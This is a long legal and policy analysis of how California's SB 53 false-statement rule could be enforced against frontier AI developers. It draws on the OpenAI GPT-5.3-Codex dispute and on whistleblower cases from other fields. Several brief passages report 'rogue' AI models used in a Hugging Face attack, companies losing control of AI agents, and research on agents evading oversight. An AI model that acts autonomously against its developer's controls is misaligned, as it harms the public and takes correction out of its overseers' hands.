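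These arguments support both a charge that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework and a separate charge that it made a misleading statement about its compliance. In the model's system card (its safety report), OpenAI wrote that it was treating the launch as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". If the framework required protections that OpenAI had not put in place, a reader could take that phrase to mean that the company had done more than it had. But OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the same document, so a careful reader would have known which safeguards it considered necessary. A court would be unlikely to find the phrase misleading without evidence that OpenAI did not believe its own explanation.

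OpenAI had also described the model's status in two ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits" high for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI cautioned in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Neither statement is probably materially false, since OpenAI said in both that it was applying the high category. But because the two differ, an analyst should quote the exact document at issue instead of relying on an executive's shorter version.

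Ambiguous wording in a framework helps a developer most against the false-statement charge. The developer can argue that its statement was true on one fair reading of the framework. If the court prefers the other reading, the developer can invoke the good-faith exception by arguing that its own reading was honest and reasonable. But that exception applies only to subdivision (e). A developer charged with failing to comply with its framework has to persuade the court that its reading was right, because the Act has no exception for reasonable mistakes about what the framework requires. The state should therefore bring both charges where the facts allow.

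Ambiguity also doesn't protect a developer that adopted its reading only after someone complained. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programmes argued that the phrase "usual and customary" price was ambiguous. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them if they had believed at the time that their claims were false. The case concerned a federal fraud statute, but the reasoning fits SB 53's good-faith requirement. The explanation in OpenAI's system card helps the company because it dates from the model's release. Internal emails from before the release could strengthen the defence, or defeat it if staff had read the framework as the Midas Project did.

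It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. Nolan treated its commitments as binding under SB 53 in February but described the framework as voluntary in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now serves as its SB 53 framework, so an analyst would have to establish which document had that role on 5 February. The answer matters more for the charge of breaking the framework than for the false-statement charge, because the rule against false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever the developer makes them.

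No ruling, settlement or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, includes a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. That section might be a response to the criticism, but it is not an admission.

The argument resumed in July after the Hugging Face attack. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so their behaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI's finding about GPT-5.3-Codex, made five months earlier, was false. But it would make a similar claim about a newer model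 much harder to defend. Johnston still acknowledged that the framework's definition of "critical" risk, the level above "high", left room for dispute. The definition refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack would qualify.

The November lawsuit does not settle the February dispute either. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the UCL and the Civil Code provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Those assurances resemble Larkfield's sentence about monitoring. A ruling on whether they were specific enough to mislead would give state lawyers some guidance for a case about a summary, although the UCL lacks SB 53's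 good-faith exception.

The Midas Project could make its case in February because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. No outsider can compare a framework with a confidential summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. For the summaries, enforcement would therefore depend mainly on whistleblowers.

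### The penalty

A large frontier developer that violates the false-statement rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so an employee who exposes a false summary cannot bring the case and has no right under SB 53 to a share of the money.

The yearly maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the Act does not define. Suppose Larkfield files four summaries in a year, each containing the four sentences quoted earlier, all materially false. The maximum is $4 million if each filing counts as one violation, and $16 million if each of the sixteen false sentences does.

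| | Filing every three months | Filing every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Each false filing counts once | $4 million | $2 million |
| Each of four false sentences per filing counts | $16 million | $8 million |

A developer that chooses a six-month schedule therefore halves its maximum exposure as well as its paperwork.

The state could argue that each false or misleading sentence is a separate violation, because the penalty applies to a developer that "makes a statement" in violation of the rule, and one document can contain several statements. The developer could cite *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), in which the California Supreme Court interpreted a similar penalty for false advertising by encyclopaedia sellers. The court counted one violation per person, however many misrepresentations the sellers made to that person. A summary goes to a single office, so the same approach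 would produce one violation per filing. *Jayhill* concerned a different statute, but it makes $4 million the safer estimate.

The $4 million total is 0.8 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can count as large, and a far smaller share for most of the companies likely to be covered. Under the earlier bill's cap of $10 million per violation, the two totals would have been $40 million and $160 million. According to the California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis, the business groups that objected to the lower cap also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a penalty. The Act does not grant that period, but a prompt correction could still persuade a court that the violation was less severe.

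The same analysis estimated that hiring enforcement staff could cost the Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a case over one false sentence in a summary might recover little more than it cost.

The state may also have little time. SB 53 sets no deadline for a penalty action, and section 340 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only one year to sue under a statute for a penalty payable to the people of the state. If that limit applies and an employee reports a July summary the following May, the Attorney General would have about two months to obtain the documents and sue. The state could argue that the year should start only when it discovers the falsehood, but relying on that argument would be unwise. It could instead ask the developer to agree in writing to suspend the deadline during the investigation.

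## What happened when insiders contradicted filings in other fields

No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's false-statement rule, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that described their own security to a government agency or the public, and whose staff, records or inspectors then contradicted them. Several US defence contractors paid to settle. The software company SolarWinds paid its regulator nothing, and Twitter is not publicly known to have paid any penalty over its former security chief's claims.

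### Defence contractors that scored themselves

US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must implement the 110 security controls in a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171 and report a score to the Department of Defense. A contractor starts with 110 points and generally loses one, three or five for each missing control, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is -203. Most contractors calculate the score themselves.

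In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104, which implied that almost every control was in place. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was -142. MORSECORP left the old score in the department's system until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for these facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

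Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, began the case in January 2023 by suing the company and its chief executive. His complaint alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. MORSECORP admitted that it had reported a score of 104 and later learned of the much lower score, but it did not admit that anyone knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. The consultant's finding mattered because MORSECORP could no longer call the error an honest mistake. The company left the score on file for the next eleven months, though it had reason to think it was badly wrong.

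SB 53 might not cover those eleven months, because it does not clearly require a developer that finds an error in a summary to correct it before the next filing.

Berich could sue under the False Claims Act, a federal law against knowingly making false claims for government money. A contractor can break it by billing for work while hiding that it has not met the contract's security requirements. A private person who knows of the fraud can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf, and the government then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the insider receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented Berich. He received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent.

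In the second case, Georgia Tech and the affiliate that holds its research contracts reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020. The government alleged that this score was false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that did not correspond to any system holding the protected information. It also alleged that one laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research did not install, update or run anti-virus tools until December 2021. The affiliate paid $875,000, of which $201,250 went to Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

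This settlement is weaker evidence of a false filing than MORSECORP's. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reports that Georgia Tech denied the allegations and did not admit liability, and no court decided whether the score was false. The sum was also small. The Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) compares it with an earlier university settlement of $1.25 million. Arnold & Porter's *School’s Back in Session* (2025) reports that the insiders alleged that the university had failed to implement the required controls and that it had hundreds of defence contracts, but the government concentrated on a single laboratory. A narrower case is easier to prove, and a state lawyer with a broad allegation about an AI developer might narrow it in the same way.

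Georgia Tech's score also shows that a precise number is not enough if nobody can tell what it measures. An AI developer could report that it monitors 98 per cent of agent sessions, but an analyst would still need to know which systems it counted.

In June 2026 a third contractor, LOGZONE, settled for $507,144 without any insider involvement. It had given itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it -170 in February 2024, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. The two scores are 28 months apart, so some of the gap could in principle reflect a real decline in LOGZONE's security. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) credits the Navy, the Army and the agency that manages defence contracts with helping the Department of Justice reach the settlement. OES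 has no comparable assessors who could make their own assessment.

Another settlement shows how a vague word can become testable. In May 2025, a contractor and the company that had bought its business agreed to pay $8.4 million over a whistleblower's allegations. The rules required "adequate" and "basic" security. A claim to have met those terms would be difficult to disprove on its own, but according to Mayer Brown (2026), the rules defined them by reference to NIST SP 800-171, so the government could check the controls one by one. If an AI developer tells OES that its safeguards are adequate, there is no such list to check unless the developer has written one into its framework.

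### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC relied on the company's own records, including presentations and messages in which staff criticised its security.

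In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan declined to dismiss the fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website. SolarWinds had told customers there that it gave staff only the access they needed and enforced the use of complex passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and that the password for one server was "solarwinds123". On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so Engelmayer decided only that the statements could be fraudulent if the SEC proved its account.

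He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company had spoken of its commitment to security in general terms. He held that no reasonable investor would rely on such language. The company's alleged weaknesses were the same throughout, so the difference in outcome came largely from the wording. Larkfield's claim that no agent had write access to production systems resembles the statements about access that survived, while a sentence such as "We take the risks of internal use extremely seriously" would resemble the general statements in the podcasts.

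The judge also dismissed claims over the risk warnings in SolarWinds' filings with the SEC. The company had warned investors that its systems were vulnerable to attack, and he accepted that more detail could have helped attackers. AI developers might use that argument to defend a vague summary, but it is weaker for a confidential document, since an attacker would first have to obtain the summary from OES or the company.

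The surviving claims never reached trial. In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed to a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it cannot sue again over the same conduct. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side pays the other's costs. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC gives no reason beyond its discretion and says the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

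The SEC had specific statements by SolarWinds and internal documents that appeared to contradict them, and a judge found that enough for the case to continue. The agency then chose to drop it, so SolarWinds should not be counted as a case in which the evidence failed. California's Attorney General is equally free to drop a case under SB 53.

### Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko ran security at Twitter until the company dismissed him in January 2022. In a complaint dated 6 July 2022, he alleged that Twitter had deceived the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, about how well the company protected users' data.

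An FTC settlement that became final in 2011 had already barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about its security, and required it to maintain a security programme that an independent auditor would assess, according to Fraud Fighters' *Twitter Cybersecurity Whistleblower Calls Out Company for Allegedly Deceiving Regulators*. The auditor, Ernst & Young, certified that the programme was appropriate for a company of Twitter's size and that its controls met or exceeded the FTC's requirements, Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Auditors Missed Lapses Later Exposed by Whistleblower* reports.

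Zatko's allegations were more specific than that assurance. He said about half of Twitter's servers ran outdated, vulnerable software and thousands of employees had wide and poorly tracked access to its core software, according to press reports quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also alleged that executives had told him to report his first findings to the board orally rather than in detailed writing. If true, this would have left investigators with less written evidence of what the directors knew. Twitter rejected his account as inaccurate.

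His figures did not directly contradict the auditor's conclusion. A programme can be "appropriate" for a company's size even if many of the company's servers need updating, depending on what those servers do and what else protects them. The FTC would have had to decide what its order required before deciding whether Twitter had misled it. According to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*, former FTC chair Jon Leibowitz expected severe consequences but said the agency would first have to investigate for itself whether a new violation had occurred.

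Zatko testified before Congress, and in August 2022 Senator Richard Blumenthal published a letter urging the FTC to investigate and seek penalties (Blumenthal, 2022). A second insider told the FTC that security problems had persisted after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. According to Blumenthal (2023), one problem was that internal controls would let any of thousands of employees take over users' accounts.

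No FTC finding on Zatko's allegations is publicly known. The $150 million that Twitter paid the FTC in 2022 did not result from his disclosures. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* dates the order for that payment to 26 May, six weeks before his complaint. The payment concerned Twitter's use of phone numbers and email addresses to target advertising, when users had supplied them for account security (EPIC 2026).

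The FTC did test a different contradiction. In December 2022 several writers posted that Twitter had given them broad access to its internal systems, which seemed to conflict with what the company had told FTC staff about its access controls. The FTC staff asked Twitter for an explanation and questioned former employees under oath. They learned that Musk had reportedly ordered full access for one outsider, but that security employees had intervened, so the writers had less access than they claimed and worked through Twitter employees who operated the systems for them. This account comes from a letter that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, sent to a congressional committee that had questioned the investigation, so she had reason to present her staff's work favourably (FTC, 2024). Even so, the staff could establish what had happened because they already had an order to enforce, people assigned to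 monitor it and a way to question witnesses.

The wider investigation was still open that month, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). In June 2026 X Corp., as Twitter is now called, asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or end it that December. The company argued that everyone responsible for the earlier failures had left, and the FTC (2026) invited public comment on that argument. In a July letter, Senator Edward Markey (2026) replied that X was Twitter's successor and that Musk had known about the orders when he bought the company. No decision on the petition is publicly known.

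### Why some cases ended in payment

| | The company's statement | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | Score of 104 | Consultant's score of -142; head of security's lawsuit | $4.6 million, with admitted facts |
| Georgia Tech | Campus-wide score of 98 | Two insiders' account of what the score covered | $875,000, no admission of liability |
| LOGZONE | Score of 110 | Government assessors' score of -170 | $507,144 |
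| SolarWinds | Named access and password controls; general assurances elsewhere | Internal presentations and messages | Specific claims survived a first challenge; SEC dropped the case |
| Twitter | Assurance that its security programme met the FTC's order | Former security chief's complaint | No known finding or penalty on his allegations |

All three contractors in the table had reported a number on a scale that someone else had defined. The common scale probably helped more than the number itself. When the consultant told MORSECORP that its score was -142, that score and the one the company had reported were supposed to measure the same controls in the same way. SB 53 has no such scale. SolarWinds shows that a statement without a number can also be specific enough to test if it describes a control that investigators can look for.

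Dated internal documents mattered most where they showed what the company knew. The consultant's finding did this at MORSECORP, and the staff presentations might have done so at SolarWinds if the case had gone to trial. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a safety team's assessment or a security ticket from before the filing date. LOGZONE's case did not start from such a document because government assessors could inspect the company's controls themselves, even more than two years after it had reported its score. An AI agent's permissions may last only a few days, so the state will often need a record made at the time.

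The effect of the reward is harder to judge. Berich, Craig and Koza all received money, but LOGZONE settled without a whistleblower, and Zatko could also have hoped for an award because the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties. The right to sue may matter more than the reward. An insider who files under the False Claims Act starts a court case that the government has to join, decline or have dismissed. If the government declines, the insider can usually continue alone. SB 53 gives employees no share of penalties and no right to sue over a false summary, so the Attorney General can leave an employee's report unanswered.

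The False Claims Act also applies because the government is paying for something, and the government can recover up to three times its losses. OES does not pay developers for their summaries. SB 53's penalty of at most $1 million per violation might still exceed what LOGZONE or Georgia Tech paid, so the sums alone do not make SB 53 look weak. But those contractors were much smaller than most companies SB 53 covers.

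Time limits are a more serious problem. The three contractors settled between four and five years after reporting their scores, and Berich did not sue until two years after MORSECORP reported its score. The False Claims Act generally allows at least six years to sue. If the one-year limit for penalties applies to SB 53, an Attorney General bound by it would have lost the chance to penalise MORSECORP's original score before Berich sued, unless the company had repeated the score or the court had counted the year from a later date.

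These cases are known because they surfaced, so they cannot show how often insiders succeed. Nobody can count the false scores that no employee noticed, and complaints that investigators rejected early attract little attention. Settlements are also imperfect evidence of wrongdoing, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial. The cases are few and insiders often had several advantages at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each advantage contributed.

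The defence cases also leave out the kind of filing that would cause California most trouble, a vague one. Contractors have to report a score to the Department of Defense, but a developer can send OES just a sentence about its strong commitment to security.

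## How often the summaries are likely to be vague

Nobody outside OES and the developers can count how many summaries are vague, because the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. OES must produce an annual report, but it has to cover only critical safety incidents and is first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports due to the Legislature. The report may leave out even the year's best-known episode, the attack on Hugging Face, because the state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

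Officials have had chances to describe the summaries, but none is known to have said publicly how many OES has received or how good they are. No copy is known to have leaked. One such chance was an Assembly committee's oversight hearing on the outcomes of SB 53, held on 27 October 2026. Lawmakers questioned executives and experts about companies losing control of AI agents, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a comprehensive package of bills, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

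The state's November recommendations are weak evidence that the summaries are vague, and they hardly change the estimate. The Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations in consultation with OES, and they propose that licensed verifiers give regulators unredacted findings about developers' models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. OES staff who had read the summaries may have contributed to that proposal, and they would have had less reason to support it if the summaries already contained what they needed. But the state would want independent findings even if every summary were excellent. Any figure for vagueness has to rest on indirect evidence and, where there is none, on assumptions.

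### What counts as vague

This section counts a statement as testable if it names the model, the use and the period, and gives a result against a stated threshold. It counts any other statement as vague. Each element rules out a reply that the developer could otherwise make to an allegation. If the developer did not name the model, it can say it meant a different version, and if it gave no period, it can say it meant a different month. If it gave a result without a threshold, an employee and a manager can agree on every fact and still dispute whether a result of "low" was true.

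Borderline sentences need rules, and these are generous to the developer:

- "All" and "no" count as naming, since a claim about every agent covers any particular one.
- A sentence in the present tense counts as giving the date of filing.
- A description of a safeguard counts as a result against a threshold if it specifies how completely the safeguard applies, e.g. "every session".

Two of the four sentences in the invented Larkfield summary pass. "No agent had write access to production systems between 1 April and 30 June" passes because it covers every model, specifies the type of access, gives dates and sets the threshold at zero. The sentence about unfiltered use of L7 passes because it specifies two approvals and a log of every session. "We monitor our coding agents and investigate unusual behaviour" fails because it doesn't name a model or commit Larkfield to monitoring any particular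 share of the agents. "Risks from internal use remain low" fails because it gives a result without a threshold.

A vague sentence can still be a half-truth, as the one about monitoring was, so a low score makes a charge against the developer harder to prove but does not rule out every charge.

Counting sentences can also mislead, because an analyst needs only one testable sentence on the subject of the allegation. If a developer writes three sentences about monitoring, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of being testable, the probability that at least one is testable is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because someone who writes one vague sentence about monitoring will probably write the next in the same way. The better measure is the share of subjects on which a summary contains at least one testable sentence.

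### Scoring three published documents

Three documents that developers have published show how the test works on real claims about internal risk. Each claim gets one point for each element.

| Claim | Model | Use | Period | Result against a threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: the company assesses internal deployment "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
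| xAI's framework of June 2026: the company carries out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026: the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, up from very low in February | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |

None of the three companies' statements is testable. OpenAI's loses the points for model and use because it refers to "some cases" without specifying which. xAI's covers all its frontier models but does not separate internal use from other use. Anthropic's rating applies to its models as a whole over a period that ended on 15 July, and press accounts of the rating give no threshold for "low". If Anthropic defines the term in its 186-page report, its score rises to three.

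The scores are weak evidence about the average summary. OpenAI's and xAI's claims come from frameworks, which contain promises rather than results. A promise can fail this test and still be enforceable. If xAI went a year without a full assessment, the state could show that it had broken its framework. Anthropic's report is more like a summary, but the table includes only its headline rating, and the body of the 186-page report must contain many sentences that are more specific. How vague the summary is depends on which of those sentences are kept when someone condenses the report for OES. A drafter who has to cut it to five pages would probably keep the rating and drop the figures behind it.

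Three claims are also too few to estimate what share are testable. Even if they had been a random sample, finding none testable would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with up to 63 per cent of all claims being testable.

A statement can have all four elements and still be hard to disprove. OpenAI's statement that it was treating the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity has all four, but the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about which safeguards that category required. A reference to a threshold counts in the test even if the threshold is badly drafted.

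Some vagueness comes from the science and would remain even if every drafter were candid. In comments on a separate governance proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that loss of control, self-improvement and even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. METR had good access and no filing to defend when it examined internal agents at four companies, but its conclusion that the agents could not make a rogue deployment "highly robust" would not earn a point for a threshold. A developer can usually be exact about a safeguard, which it controls and keeps logs on, but will find it much harder to be exact about how likely a model is to misbehave.

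Developers also have no shared format for reporting risk precisely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the companies' policies share some elements, such as timelines for evaluations, but that each takes its own approach to managing risk. Two developers could both report that a model stayed below their second risk tier and mean quite different things. Each statement could be tested against that developer's own framework, but OES could not use one to judge the other.

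### Evidence from frameworks, indices and company reports

The developers' published frameworks are the closest proxy for the summaries, since the same companies write both and both concern catastrophic risk. Researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept them.

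That finding applies only partly to the summaries. A framework loses points for missing topics as well as for vague wording, so the median of 18 per cent does not measure the share of sentences that are testable. Several of the companies have since issued new frameworks, and most of the twelve probably do not have to file summaries. But a framework often supplies the thresholds for a summary, so if it does not define acceptable risk, the person drafting the summary has nothing to compare a result with.

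Studies of whether companies keep their promises show a weakness on matters that only insiders can see. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about commitments made in 2023. The companies did worst on securing unreleased model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 scored zero. Weight security is something an internal-use summary might cover. But the study measured public disclosure, and companies have a good reason not to publish the details of their security. They could give OES in confidence what they withheld from the public, so this evidence probably makes the summaries look vaguer than they are.

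General transparency indices are less direct evidence. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the indicators concern how companies build and release models and how people use them, so an analyst can infer almost nothing about internal use from the average. The spread in scores is more useful. If the summaries vary anywhere near as much, the average will describe few of them, and an analyst will learn more from knowing which developer filed the summary.

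The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index does address internal deployment, and credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to that use. But its graders looked at whether a company has a policy and how good it is, so a company could earn credit for covering internal deployment and still send OES a single sentence about it.

The most developed measures of vague wording come from research on stock market filings. American public companies must describe their main risks in annual reports to the SEC, and critics have long complained that they copy general warnings from one another. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, used software to count specific items in these descriptions, such as names, places, dates and sums of money, and divided the count by the length of the text. More specific disclosures were associated with stronger market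 reactions and with analysts being better able to assess the company's underlying risk. A similar program could score the summaries in minutes, although it would also count names and dates that had nothing to do with risk.

Two further studies differ on what happens when disclosure becomes compulsory. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, less specific and more repetitive between 1996 and 2013. New official requirements explained most of the added length, and risk disclosures were among the main contributors. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) compared risk disclosures before and after the SEC made them mandatory. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at higher risk of being sued described more risks and revised the wording more from year to year. The other companies improved after the mandate,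 and the gap closed.

Nelson and Pritchard's result suggests that liability does not always produce vague writing. But federal law protects companies' forecasts from lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings, so a company facing lawsuits benefited from being specific. SB 53's good-faith exception protects honest and reasonable statements whether or not they are detailed. SEC staff also review companies' annual reports and ask about weak passages, and investors can compare one company's report with another's. OES has no duty to review the summaries, and a developer never sees its competitors' filings. Summaries due every three months therefore seem more likely to become repetitive, as Dyer and colleagues describe, than specific, especially if little has changed since the last one.

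All these proxies involve public documents, so they cannot show how much difference confidentiality makes. Two episodes from 2026 offer conflicting evidence. The companies in METR's study of internal agents gave it facts that they could keep from publication, which suggests that developers will tell a trusted reader more than they tell the public. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies, but that is one side's account in a lawsuit, and a company under investigation has particular reasons for caution. METR could also ask follow-up questions, while OES may only receive what the developer sends. A summary filed in an ordinary quarter is probably less detailed than what METR received and more detailed than OpenAI's alleged responses.

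### Reasons to write in general terms

A developer's lawyers know that a specific sentence is more likely to turn out false than a general one, which rarely will. The fine alone gives them little reason for caution, even if a court imposed the maximum of $1 million for each false sentence. Suppose a developer includes twenty specific sentences, each with a 2 per cent chance that the state will prove it materially false. The expected penalty is at most $400,000, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to file. Lawyers are more likely to worry about the other consequences of a case, such as subpoenas, questioning of engineers under oath and headlines about misleading the state.

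Nothing in the filing process encourages developers to be more specific. Cal OES offers no template on its public page, and guides for companies add little. The National Law Review covers the duty to file in a single sentence, and Mondaq's guide for general counsel treats the filings as dates to put in the calendar. A lawyer with a deadline and no list of what to include will tend to look for the shortest document that complies.

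Specific statements also go out of date quickly. If a company's staff switch to a new version of a model every few weeks, a sentence about one version may be irrelevant a month after filing. The company can reuse general wording in its next summary without revising it.

Although the summaries are confidential, someone could steal one from OES, as business groups warned. A list of which agents have access to which systems would help an attacker, so a developer could honestly believe that a vague summary is safer for the public as well as for itself.

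### Reasons to be specific

The same confidentiality makes detail less risky than it would be in a published report. A developer can describe a monitoring failure to OES without expecting immediate press coverage.

A filing can also be too thin to count as a "compliant document". A developer that filed a single sentence of reassurance could be accused of having summarised nothing. Developers therefore have to include some detail, though probably not much.

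General wording is also less safe than it looks, because it can turn out to be a half-truth. If Larkfield had written that monitoring covered two-thirds of its agents from 3 to 17 June and all of them for the rest of the quarter, the security engineer's report would have confirmed the summary. A precise statement that includes the bad news is easier to defend than a general one that omits it. Drafters can only include bad news they know about, so this protection works best in companies where the security team reads the draft.

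Developers may want credibility with the state while it decides how strictly to regulate them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a public post in which OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Leathley reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October supporting a power for courts to block AI programs that pose severe risks. A company with such positions would look bad if officials found its own filings empty. But the legislators who write the next law will probably never read the summaries, so a developer gains more credibility from a public report than from a confidential one.

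Writing a detailed summary also takes some companies less work than others. A company that already writes long internal assessments can copy specific passages into a summary in an afternoon, whereas a company that assesses internal use once a year, or only in some cases, would have to do new work first. The developers that publish most are therefore likely to file the most detailed summaries.

These incentives probably make the summaries exact in some places and vague in others. Developers have good reason to be exact about safeguards that they can check and are proud of, such as approvals for unfiltered models. They have less reason to be exact about the level of risk, because the methods for assessing it are poor and the wording could embarrass them later. An employee who reports that a safeguard failed is therefore more likely to find a testable statement in the summary than one who reports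 that managers played down a risk rating.

### The chance that an allegation meets a testable statement

A rough calculation brings these points together. For an allegation to meet a testable statement, the summary has to address the subject of the allegation (coverage), contain a testable statement on that subject (specificity), and apply to the time of the alleged event (correct period). The chance of all three is the product:

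chance = coverage × specificity × correct period

Every input is an assumption. No one has measured any of them for a real summary.

| | Coverage | Specificity | Correct period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Central case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| High case | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

In the central case, about one allegation in seven can be checked against a testable statement in a summary. The share is one in 33 in the low case and one in two in the high case. Even when an allegation can be checked, it may agree with the statement, or the employee may be mistaken.

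The central figure for coverage assumes that the summary addresses the subject of half of all allegations. Some allegations will concern smaller models, which the summaries need not cover. Others will concern training or evaluation, which a developer may not regard as internal use. Engadget reports that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents. This suggests OpenAI sees a gap there in the current law, though the proposal concerns monitoring, not the summaries.

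The specificity estimate has the weakest support. The published claims scored earlier suggest a figure near the low case, but confidentiality and the ease of describing safeguards would raise it. The central value of 0.4 is a compromise between the two.

Suppose a developer files ten days after the end of each 91-day quarter, as Larkfield did, and alleged events are spread evenly through the quarter. If an employee reports an event 75 days after it happened, a summary covering that date already exists only if the event fell in the last 65 days of the quarter, a chance of 65 ÷ 91, or 0.71. If the employee waits 92 days, the chance rises to 0.90. For a developer that files every six months, the chance after 75 days is only 0.36, and the employee would have to wait about 100 days for an even chance. The state can improve these odds by waiting for the next summary, but by then the developer may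 have heard about the allegation and worded the summary with it in mind.

### Where the calculation could mislead

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the inputs are correlated. Suppose half of the developers have coverage of 0.8 and specificity of 0.7, the other half have 0.2 and 0.1, and employees of both groups make equally many allegations. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the central case, but the true chance is 0.20 rather than 0.14, because most of the matches come from the developers that file detailed summaries. The chance is 0.39 for an allegation against one of those developers and 0.014 for an allegation against one of the others. An analyst who knows which developer the allegation concerns should use figures for that developer, even rough ones, instead of the averages.

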